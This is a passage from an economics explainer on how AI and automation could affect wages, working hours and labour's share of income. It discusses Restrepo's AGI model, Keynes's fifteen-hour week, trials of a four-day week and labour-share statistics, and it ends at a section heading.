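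Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. If production needs rare earths or other materials that neither people nor machines can make, doubling the workers and the compute does not double output. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in that case, since the zone without AGI would have to compete for the same materials.

Another difficulty is that people sometimes want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch to see them struggle. They don't think this threatens Restrepo's conclusions about growth, because an economy can grow indefinitely without automating everything. But it could matter much more for pay. If people always spent 5% of their income on human performers, workers would receive at least that 5%, and their total pay would rise as the economy grew. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that enough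 compute can make up for any missing human quality.

Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18. Better algorithms have more than made up for this so far. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too. If progress in both hardware and algorithms ran out, a machine might be able to do a job but still cost more than the person doing it.

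### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about AGI with the idea of comparative advantage, which they first developed to explain trade between countries. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would. A person can be worse than a machine at everything and still have a comparative advantage in something.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, applies this to AI. In Smith's example, the same compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but the total value is highest, at $2,200, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. As in Restrepo's model, the person has a job because compute is limited and has more valuable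 uses.

This shows that some work would remain for people, but not that it would pay well. If the human doctor's appointment were worth only $2, the AI would still do the engineering and the doctor would still see the patient, but for $2 at most. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also argues that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy food.

Smith is more hopeful about pay. He argues that as AI makes society richer, people will spend more on AI's best uses, which raises the cost of using AI for anything else, so human pay can keep rising. Restrepo's model does not support this, because the value of one more unit of compute falls to A as compute becomes plentiful, and wages level off.

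### Leontief's horses

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things but still lost their jobs, and the economist Wassily Leontief expected the same to happen to human labour. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, report that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. By 1960 only three million horses were left. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses per person in England, and later the United States, had held steady or risen for 600 years before 1900. Human work has survived two centuries of mechanisation, but the example of horses makes that record less reassuring than it seems.

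Leontief wrote in 1983 that feeding farm horses less, the equivalent of cutting their pay, could not delay their replacement by tractors. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints the passage. Leontief's *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) also uses horses to show a flaw in the usual measure of productivity. Dividing the harvest by the number of horses makes them look increasingly productive as tractors replace them, so rising output per worker cannot show whether an economy still needs its workers.

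Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people differ from horses partly because people want to deal with other people, for instance in restaurants and classrooms. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) suggests that religious work and the oversight of AI might also stay human for good, but regards customers' present trust in human experts as a temporary barrier to automation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own machines, vote and revolt. Leontief had already pointed out that people can vote. These powers might protect people's incomes, but they would not make their labour more valuable.

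Conversable Economist looks back at Leontief's forecast more than three decades later and finds that unemployment did not rise steadily after 1982 as he had feared, though inequality did. That is a fair assessment of the computers of the time, which could replace people in far fewer tasks than the machines Restrepo describes.

### Competing for land and energy

Smith attributes the horses' fate to their need for scarce things that motor vehicles used more profitably, mainly city land for stables and people's time to look after them. AI and people both need energy and land, which are harder to expand than the number of machines.

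Epoch AI uses a standard production formula to show why this matters. With invented exponents, it could be:

> output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

AGI systems count as labour. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while the amount of land stays the same, output rises about 500-fold but the wage halves. Land rents also rise about 500-fold, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. Growing food takes land, so a worker in this much richer economy might not be able to afford enough to eat.

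When people did all the work, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because the number of workers would shrink until pay recovered. Machines do not need food, so if they could do all the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which could be far below subsistence.

Better technology pushes wages up. In the example, doubling it would restore the old wage. Epoch AI considers it plausible that faster innovation will support wages for many years after AGI, but not indefinitely, because even 1% growth a year would raise productivity by a factor of 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The essay puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are the author's guesses, not results of the model.

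Smith agrees that this is the main danger and compares it to the Colorado River, where farms use most of the water and households sometimes run short. He expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to limit how much land and energy data centres use. He also doubts that energy is the main limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If chips stay scarce for reasons unrelated to land or energy, AI cannot outbid people for everything.

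Restrepo points out that wages and rents combined would rise even if wages fell. In the example, rents rise so much that landowners could easily compensate workers for their losses, but workers who own no land would not automatically receive any of this money. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have income from other sources. Their essay, *Life after work*, appears on the website of the automation company Mechanize.

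### The tasks that hold growth back

All of this assumes machines can do everything. Until they can, the tasks they cannot do limit how fast the economy grows. Suppose making anything takes 100 equally long steps, all essential, and machines do some of them instantly and for free. Workers then spread out over the remaining steps. If machines do 2 steps, output rises by 2%. It doubles if they do 50, rises tenfold at 90, and a hundredfold at 99.

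In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calls the remaining steps weak links. He points out that computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once machines take over the vast majority of these links.

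Weak links also support wages. In the example, machines cost nothing, so all the income goes to the workers, and pay rises a hundredfold when machines do 99 steps. Once machines can do the last step too, nobody needs to hire a person at that wage, and in an economy like Restrepo's the wage would drop to the cost of replacing the worker. Pay could therefore peak just before machines can do the last step.

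The main disagreement is over how long the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that in the American industries they studied, machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to a summary of their talk at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, explosive growth is possible but about 75 years away. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in the same work, output is only 4% higher by 2040.

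In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, AI brings rapid progress everywhere and the economy is growing 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come sooner than they do. Both agree that weak links slow growth, but they disagree about how quickly AI will remove them, and a model fitted to past automation cannot settle that.

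### Scenarios for 2030

Jones also helped write *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper published in September that sets out scenarios for the next few years in the United States. It uses a version of the task model in which AI directly affects only cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. According to Anthropic's plain-language guide to the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, these jobs employ 62% of all workers.

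AI either helps a person do a cognitive task faster or does the task alone. As AI does more tasks alone, firms need fewer cognitive workers, and their pay falls behind other workers' pay. Higher output also raises demand for work that AI does not do, such as construction. Displaced cognitive workers look for jobs there, but changing occupation is slow, so unemployment rises if cognitive jobs disappear faster than other occupations hire. Returns to capital also rise until investment catches up.

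| United States at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks in which AI plays a part | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| National output (GDP), compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
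| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of income instead of 60%, but the economy is a third larger, so together they earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Capital owners receive nearly all of the extra output. Office workers lose about as much as other workers gain, and almost 18% of office workers are unemployed.

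These results depend heavily on how fast capital grows. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. If investors respond a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage is 9% lower, and if they supply as much capital as firms want at the old return, it is 30% higher. The results also depend on how freely pay can fall. With fully flexible pay, cognitive wages drop by 42% and hardly anyone is unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, wages hold up but 24% of cognitive workers are out of work.

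Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers about AI imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ little before the end of 2027, so the stable employment figures of late 2026 are consistent with any of them.

The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so it is weak evidence on whether a few workers could supply everyone with material goods. In its extreme scenario, pay outside offices rises by a third because machines cannot do that work. If robots could, electricians and builders would lose this advantage and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. The model also leaves out the spiral of lost wages and falling spending that the Triple Revolution committee feared in 1964.

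Anthropic sells the kind of AI the scenarios describe, so it benefits commercially when people believe AI will soon be powerful. Some of the assumptions also rest on its own data. For example, the estimates of how much AI does alone draw on how customers use Claude. But the equations and assumptions are public, and outside economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, commented on a draft. Restrepo has been on an Anthropic advisory council since May 2025. Anthropic reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, some thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data, and some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all.

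## Why has higher output not brought a fifteen-hour week?

Keynes expected people to have very little work left to do long before machines could do all of it. He had presented versions of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* since 1928, and the essay appeared in two parts in *The Nation & Athenaeum* in October 1930, when the Great Depression had made his readers gloomy. He told them they were mistaking the economy's growing pains for old age.

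### What Keynes predicted

Keynes based his forecast on compound growth. By his account, living standards in the civilised centres had at most doubled in the four thousand years before 1700, but had since risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States, despite enormous population growth. He concluded that by 2030 people in the "progressive countries" would live between four and eight times as well as in 1930, if there were no important wars or increase in population. He thought that within his readers' lifetimes, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort.

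Keynes expected rapid technical change to cause technological unemployment, but he called this a "temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought it meant that, in the long run, mankind was solving its economic problem.

Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying those needs puts them above others. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and then to prefer spending their energy on something other than getting richer.

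Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week late in his essay, as a remedy for idleness. He feared that people trained to strive would suffer a "nervous breakdown" without work, as he thought some wives of wealthy men already had. He believed everybody would need some work to be contented, so people would share what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Jericho (2026), in *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*, points out that the fifteen hours are an estimate of how much work people would want to do. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, doubts that Keynes expected a fifteen-hour week to be normal by 2030. Keynes did warn that people would have to go on honouring money-making for at least another hundred years. But he also asked readers to imagine being eight times better off in 2030, and what follows strongly suggests a large fall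 in hours by then.

### How the predictions have fared

Keynes's forecast of living standards has held up well. American output per person was about $8,900 in 1930 and $68,500 in 2024, both in 2017 prices, according to the US national accounts. That is a 7.7-fold rise, near the top of his range with six years to go. Bibow finds that Western Europe has also met the forecast, despite the Second World War.

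Keynes was also about right on farm work, at least for the crops best suited to machines. By 1965, growing wheat in the United States took between a quarter and a third of the farm hours it had taken in 1930.

The record on technological unemployment is less clear. Skidelsky argued in 2012 that it had been rising since the 1980s, on the grounds that rich countries had never regained the full employment of the 1950s and 1960s. The United States has since done so by the headline unemployment rate, which fell to 3.4% in 2023, its lowest since 1969. That rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

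Hours are where Keynes went wrong. Americans worked an average of 38 hours a week in 1950 and work 34 now, according to Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*. At today's productivity, output rises and falls roughly in line with hours, so the week that would buy the average 1930 standard is:

> 34 hours × ($8,900 ÷ $68,500) = 4.4 hours

Matching the standard of living of 1929, before the slump, would now take 4.9 hours of work a week. A fifteen-hour week would pay for about 3.4 times the 1930 standard, roughly what the average American had in the late 1970s. These estimates assume that the same share of people work and that an hour produces as much in a short week as in a long one. Price indices also compare living standards in 1930 and today poorly, because nobody in 1930 could buy an antibiotic, and an hour of someone else's care now costs far more relative to goods.

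### Working hours since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, collected the weekly hours of full-time production workers outside farming.

| Hours a week | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000, men | 2000, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.0 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 39.1 | 43.3 | 37.2 |
| Britain | 56.9 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 38.9 |
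| France | 66.1 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| Germany | 67.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| Australia | 56.2 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 39.6 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 38.5 |

Keynes wrote just after the steepest fall in working hours on record. Between 1913 and 1929, the American week shortened by more than ten hours and the German week by eleven. If the American week had kept shrinking at that speed, it would have reached fifteen hours around 1980. But the interwar years were exceptional. Huberman and Minns put the usual decline at 0.30% a year before 1913 and 0.35% after 1950.

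In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) examined yearly hours worked per person, including people without jobs, in 25 countries from 1870 to 1998. Hours fell by 0.46% a year, which halves them in about 150 years. At that rate, today's American week would reach fifteen hours around 2200.

The post-war United States looks like an exception, because hours per American of working age have shown no trend since 1950. Boppart and Krusell attribute this to more women taking paid jobs, which offset a continued fall in hours per worker.

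Longer education explains only a little of the decline in hours. Boppart and Krusell report that the time Americans spent on school and homework, averaged over the population, rose by less than two hours a week between 1900 and 2005. Hours of paid work per person aged 14 and over fell by about a quarter in the same period, so most of the reduction became free time or unpaid work.

Retirement and holidays matter more, and the length of the working week does not reflect them. The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that people spent about 30% of their lives working in 1870 and spend about 10% now. An American who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years and dies at 79 has worked 72,000 hours, or just over 10% of a lifetime. That averages 23 hours a week from age 18 until death. A German who works that country's average of 1,330 hours a year for the same 40 years averages about 17 hours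 a week, close to the 15 Keynes predicted. However, Germans get most of this free time after they retire, and part-time jobs lower their average annual hours.

The gap in working hours between Europe and the United States is about fifty years old on most measures. In the early 2000s, Americans averaged 25.1 hours of work a week per person of working age, Germans 18.6 and the French about 18, according to the economists Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote in *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe* (2005). Much of the difference comes from weeks worked, which number 46 a year in the United States and 40 in France. Output per hour is similar, so Americans' longer hours bring them higher incomes but less free time than Europeans.

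Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos (2018) found that adults in poor countries work about 50% more hours than adults in rich countries. Boppart and Krusell found that across 21 countries between 1955 and 2010, hours fell most where productivity grew fastest, except in South Korea.

### How a pay rise changes the working week

Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, and her pay doubles to $40 an hour. An hour off now costs her $40 in lost wages instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she could also earn her old weekly pay of $800 in 20 hours, so she can afford more free time. This is the income effect.

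A fixed tax of $800 a week, imposed when her pay doubles, would separate the two effects. She would still take home $800 for 40 hours, but each extra hour would now bring her $40, so she might choose to work 46. If the government then returned the $800, an extra hour would still pay $40 but she would be much better off, and she might cut her week to 35 hours. In this example, the substitution effect adds 6 hours and the income effect takes away 11. She ends up with $1,400 a week and five more hours of free time than before the raise, so she has taken most of the raise as money.

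Boppart and Krusell show that this is roughly how whole countries have behaved. Hours can fall steadily in a steadily growing economy only if the income effect is somewhat stronger than the substitution effect:

> new hours = old hours × (rise in productivity)^−ν

Here ν measures how much the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. A value of about 0.2 fits hours that fall by just under 0.5% a year while productivity grows by 2 to 2.5%, and it also gives the woman's 35 hours. With the same ν, an eightfold rise in productivity cuts a 48-hour week to 32 hours, close to the current American average. Cutting it to fifteen hours would have required a ν of 0.56. Keynes correctly predicted that hours would fall as productivity rose, but he greatly overestimated how much.

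The formula treats hours as something people choose, and it does not explain why ν is 0.2.

### Four explanations for long hours

**Unequal gains.** The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2017) that Keynes was right about average income but overlooked how unevenly people would share it. Skidelsky also thinks that the well-off have taken most of the gains since the 1980s, and that most people are therefore not four or five times better off than in 1930.

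American factory workers earned about 55 cents an hour in 1930, or roughly $10.60 in 2025 prices, and they now earn about $29. Their real hourly pay has risen less than threefold, while output per person has risen almost eightfold. At today's pay, a factory worker on Keynes's fifteen-hour week would earn about the same, after inflation, as a typical factory worker did in a week in 1930, when the weekly wage was about $23.

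The comparison exaggerates the gap, because hourly pay leaves out health insurance and pension contributions and because the consumer price index has probably overstated inflation. Output per person has also grown because more women have paid jobs. Low pay does not seem to be the main reason for long hours, since the best-paid do not work the least. They did in the 1890s, but Dora Costa (2000) found that by 1991 the best-paid Americans worked the longest days. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman, as summarised by Huberman and Minns, suggest that people work extra hours to get promoted when pay is very unequal, because moving up then raises their pay more.

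**New and relative wants.** Skidelsky also blames advertising for keeping people's wants ahead of their incomes. The economist Robert Frank argues that many ordinary aims, not just vain ones, depend on what others spend. If good schools are in expensive districts and every family works five more hours a week to afford a house there, house prices rise and the same families end up in the same houses.

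People compete less over free time than over income. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 people at an American school of public health whether they would rather have more in absolute terms or more than others. About half would have accepted half the income if it put them ahead of everyone else, but far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays. If people compete over income but not over free time, they will work longer than they would all prefer. The survey was small and its choices were hypothetical, and it does not explain why Americans would be more competitive than Germans.

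The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain nearly all of the gap in working hours between Americans and Europeans. By his estimates, an American who produced an extra $100 in the mid-1990s could consume about $60 of it after taxes on pay and purchases, while a German or French worker could consume about $41. European taxes had been lower in the early 1970s, when Europeans worked as much as Americans.

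Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote reply that studies of individual workers find much weaker responses to tax than would be needed to explain the gap in hours between the United States and Europe. They attribute most of the gap to European unions and labour laws, which cut hours and lengthened holidays when industries declined. People also value holidays more when friends and family are off at the same time, so a law that gives some people longer holidays can change a whole country's habits.

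Huberman and Minns think both accounts start too late. European hours fell faster than American ones from 1870, when taxes were low everywhere, and the countries Europeans had settled already had fewer days off than Europe. The right to vote affected hours before unions did. Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893 and then passed laws that limited working time, and its week fell from 72 hours in 1870 to about 60 in 1913. The few limits in Ontario, Canada's most progressive province, had no force, and the Canadian week rose from 57 hours in 1870 to almost 63 in 1900 before falling to about 58 in 1913. But the table shows that full-time weeks were still longer in Germany than in the United States in 1980, so the modern gap in weekly hours has not simply persisted since the nineteenth century. Huberman and Minns doubt that government policy can shorten hours in New Zealand, which Henning (2019)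 disputes in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, using the country's history.

Employers can save money by having fewer people work longer hours. If a firm pays $30 an hour and spends another $10,000 a year on insurance and training for each employee, someone who works 2,000 hours a year costs it $35 an hour. If two people share the job, the cost rises to $40 an hour. Expensive machinery gives firms a similar reason to keep shifts long. Huberman and Minns report that American steelmakers shortened the week only in the 1920s, under political pressure and after immigration had fallen sharply. Employers also pay for some time that produces little. In a 2018 survey by Schawbel of 3,000 employees in eight countries, 45% thought they could easily finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions.

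The same survey partly supports Keynes's belief that people would still want to work. When asked how many days they would work if their pay stayed the same, only 4% of respondents said none. 34% chose four days, the most popular answer, and 28% chose five.

### Trials of a four-day week

Researchers have tested whether firms can give workers productivity gains as time off. In these trials, staff usually work 80% of their previous hours for full pay and agree to produce as much as before, so output per hour has to rise by 25%.

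*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* describes two early trials. In Iceland, 2,500 public employees, about 1% of the workforce, went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 between 2015 and 2020. They reported less stress and better health, but the comparison with 354 other staff did not adjust for differences between the groups. In Britain, 61 firms with 2,900 employees cut the week from 40 hours to 32 for six months in 2022. That trial compared participants only with themselves before the change.

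The largest trial of a four-day week so far followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. The sociologists Wen Fan and Juliet Schor and their colleagues published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Each organisation first spent about eight weeks cutting wasteful work such as needless meetings. Employees answered the same questions about their wellbeing two weeks before the trial and six months into it. At six months they reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, and the gains remained after twelve months.

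The researchers also surveyed staff at 12 firms that kept their normal hours and found no similar improvement. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that employees in the trial worked about five hours a week less on average, well short of a full day. According to Gizmodo, people whose hours fell by eight or more gained the most, which suggests the shorter week itself helped.

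The study's main weakness is that the firms volunteered. Employers who expect a four-day week to go badly do not sign up, so the results probably overstate what a law or a general agreement would achieve. The 12 comparison firms had shown interest but not joined, and whatever held them back might also affect their staff. Employees reported all the outcomes themselves, and they had an interest in keeping the extra day off. The study did not measure productivity across the firms, but more than 90% of them kept the shorter week, which suggests it did not cost them much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Viability of the Four-Day Workweek* reports steady or better productivity across the 245 organisations that Schor's team has studied. The researchers call for randomised trials.

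Some work cannot be done in fewer hours. A hospital that needs one nurse on a ward day and night has 168 hours a week to cover. That takes 4.2 nurses working 40 hours each, or 5.25 working 32. An office can shorten its week by dropping meetings, but the hospital has to hire a quarter more nurses.

### Do people who use AI work less?

So far AI has shortened some people's tasks but has not clearly shortened anyone's working week. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half had saved almost no time. People who saved more time did not produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that they took the gain mostly as slack on the job. If so, AI is giving workers some free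 time, but only while they still have to be at work.

American time diaries instead link exposure to AI with longer working hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses about 124,000 diaries from 2004 to 2023 to compare occupations by how closely their tasks match AI patents. Over the whole period, moving from an occupation a quarter of the way up this ranking to one three-quarters of the way up was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. The difference grew by 3.75 hours after the release of ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI lengthens hours by making an hour of work more valuable, which is the substitution effect again, and by helping employers monitor staff. The extra hours were greatest where workers had little bargaining power. But the study measures what AI could do in an occupation, not who uses it, and has only one year of data after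 ChatGPT.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that software developers at one company that aimed to double output were active on about one more day a month after adopting AI, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Those figures overstate the increase in working time, because every extra piece of code leaves a timestamp that counts as activity. Using official records, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed working hours in Denmark by less than 2% either way.

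### A two- or three-day week

Business leaders have nevertheless revived Keynes's forecast. In 2025 Bill Gates raised the possibility of a two-day week, and Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has since predicted a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades. Jeff Bezos has said that AI could let some people support a family on three days' work.

Whether that is possible depends on hourly pay. The table shows how much hourly pay would have to rise to keep weekly pay unchanged, and how long productivity growth would take to produce that rise if workers received all of the gain and took all of it as shorter hours.

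| Working week | Rise in hourly pay needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 25% | 11 | 8 |
| 3½ days | 43% | 18 | 12 |
| 3 days | 67% | 26 | 17 |
| 2 days | 150% | 46 | 31 |

Productivity growth could deliver a three-and-a-half-day week on Dimon's timetable if all of it went to shorter hours. But since 1870 people have taken only about a fifth of it that way. At that rate, with productivity growing 2% a year, the three-and-a-half-day week would arrive in about 90 years.

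Schawbel, who supports shorter weeks, expects firms to fill the time that AI frees with new tasks, as he thinks they did after the personal computer and the internet arrived. The former US labour secretary Robert Reich objects that a four-day week will probably come with four days' pay, Futurism reports. He is right if hourly pay does not rise, and in several countries it has risen more slowly than productivity. In Australia, according to Jericho, productivity rose 43% and real hourly wages 41% in the twenty years to 1991, but since then productivity has risen 56% and wages 42%.

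The economist Dean Baker doubts that AI will raise productivity very fast, but argues in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (October 2026) that even a huge rise need not reduce employment, because countries can shorten the working year. Americans work about 1,800 hours a year, Canadians 1,690, the French 1,500 and Germans 1,330. In his example, 150 million Americans now work 270 billion hours a year, and AI raises productivity by a third. He says the same output would then take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker, but that would require a rise of a half. A rise of a third would reduce the work to 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker, which is about what Germans work already.

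As Tabarrok puts it, 40% unemployment and a three-day week for everyone are the same in terms of labour. Baker's example keeps output fixed, so nobody gets a raise. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, he cites 1947–73 as a precedent. American productivity grew by about 3% a year in that period without mass unemployment, and about a third of private-sector workers were in unions in the 1950s. But Americans took most of those gains as pay, and the full-time week shortened by less than four hours between 1950 and 1970.

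Sharing out work also requires people who can do one another's jobs, and displaced paralegals would need years of training to take over electricians' hours. Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote found that Europe's "work less, work all" campaigns gave people more time off but do not seem to have raised employment.

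## Who receives the income when production needs fewer workers?

Shorter hours on full pay, like higher wages, benefit only people who have jobs, and only if employers pass on the gain in productivity. American employers have passed on less of it since about 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in American business at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and was still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. If it had stayed at 63.9% with the same output, the average worker would now earn about a fifth more.

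Most of the decline in labor's share of income came too early for AI to explain it. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By about 2010 the share was near 57%. It is still falling, but the latest drop is small by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, or a little under one percentage point, according to preliminary figures in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

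### How solid is the fall?

Statisticians cannot observe the labour share directly, because a self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If the plumber earns $100,000 in 2,000 hours and employees earn $35 an hour, the bureau counts $70,000 as labour income and the rest as capital income. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that this method accounts for a third of the apparent decline in the labour share, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*.

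The way national accounts treat software also affects the labour share. Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100 and pays 70 in wages, including 10 to programmers who write software for the firm itself. National accounts used to treat that software as a running cost, which made the labour share 70%. They now treat it as an investment, which adds 10 to both output and capital income and cuts the labour share to 64%, though nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) argued that this change explains the whole decline in the American labour share. But undoing the change goes too far when the question is who receives the income, because the firm's owners own the software and collect what it earns.

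The Commerce Department counts only employees' pay and benefits, which avoids guessing about the self-employed. These came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since at least 1929. This share is lower than the bureau's partly because gross domestic income includes the income of the self-employed and the rent on people's homes.

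The evidence that labor's share of income has fallen is weaker for other countries. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the share had fallen since the early 1980s in most countries and industries, and attributed about half of the fall to cheaper computers and other equipment. But Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) found that outside the United States much of the decline came from housing and how the self-employed were counted. After they adjusted for both, the share was roughly stable in most other rich countries.

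The International Labour Organization estimates that workers' share of global income fell slightly between 2004 and 2024, by 1.6 percentage points, with almost half of the decline during the pandemic years. As a result, workers received $2.4 trillion less in 2024 than they would have if their share had not fallen, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports that labour income grew by 53% over those two decades, about five points less than productivity. Workers worldwide therefore received most, but not all, of the growth.

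### Productivity and typical pay

The labour share includes the salaries of chief executives and surgeons, so it can hold steady while most workers' pay lags behind productivity. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with links to trade unions, tracks production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about four-fifths of private-sector employees. By its estimates, net output per hour rose 61.8% between 1979 and 2020, while these workers' hourly pay and benefits rose 17.5% after inflation. In the three decades before 1979, the two had grown at almost the same rate.

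The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining position, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. It calls technology a distraction from these causes.

In *Productivity and Pay* (2018), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers examined whether pay grows faster when productivity does. In American data from 1973 to 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in the median worker's pay. For production and non-supervisory workers, the extra pay growth was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

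These findings are compatible with the institute's. Suppose each point of productivity growth adds one point to pay growth, but weaker unions and other forces subtract one point a year. If productivity grows 1.5% a year, pay grows 0.5%, and over forty years a wide gap opens between pay and productivity, even though faster productivity growth would still raise pay.

Stansbury and Summers also calculated that typical pay would have been about 41% higher by 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its 1949–73 rate. They estimated that the median worker would have earned about 33% more if pay had become no more unequal since 1973, and 4 to 8% more if the labour share had not fallen. Rising inequality among workers has therefore held down the typical American's pay more than the shift of income from labour to capital has.

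They largely agree with the institute about technology. They reasoned that if technology had caused the gap, the gap should have widened most when productivity grew fastest, and it did not. In their second paper, published in 2020, they attributed much of the fall in the labour share to declining worker power.

### What automation did to wages and wealth

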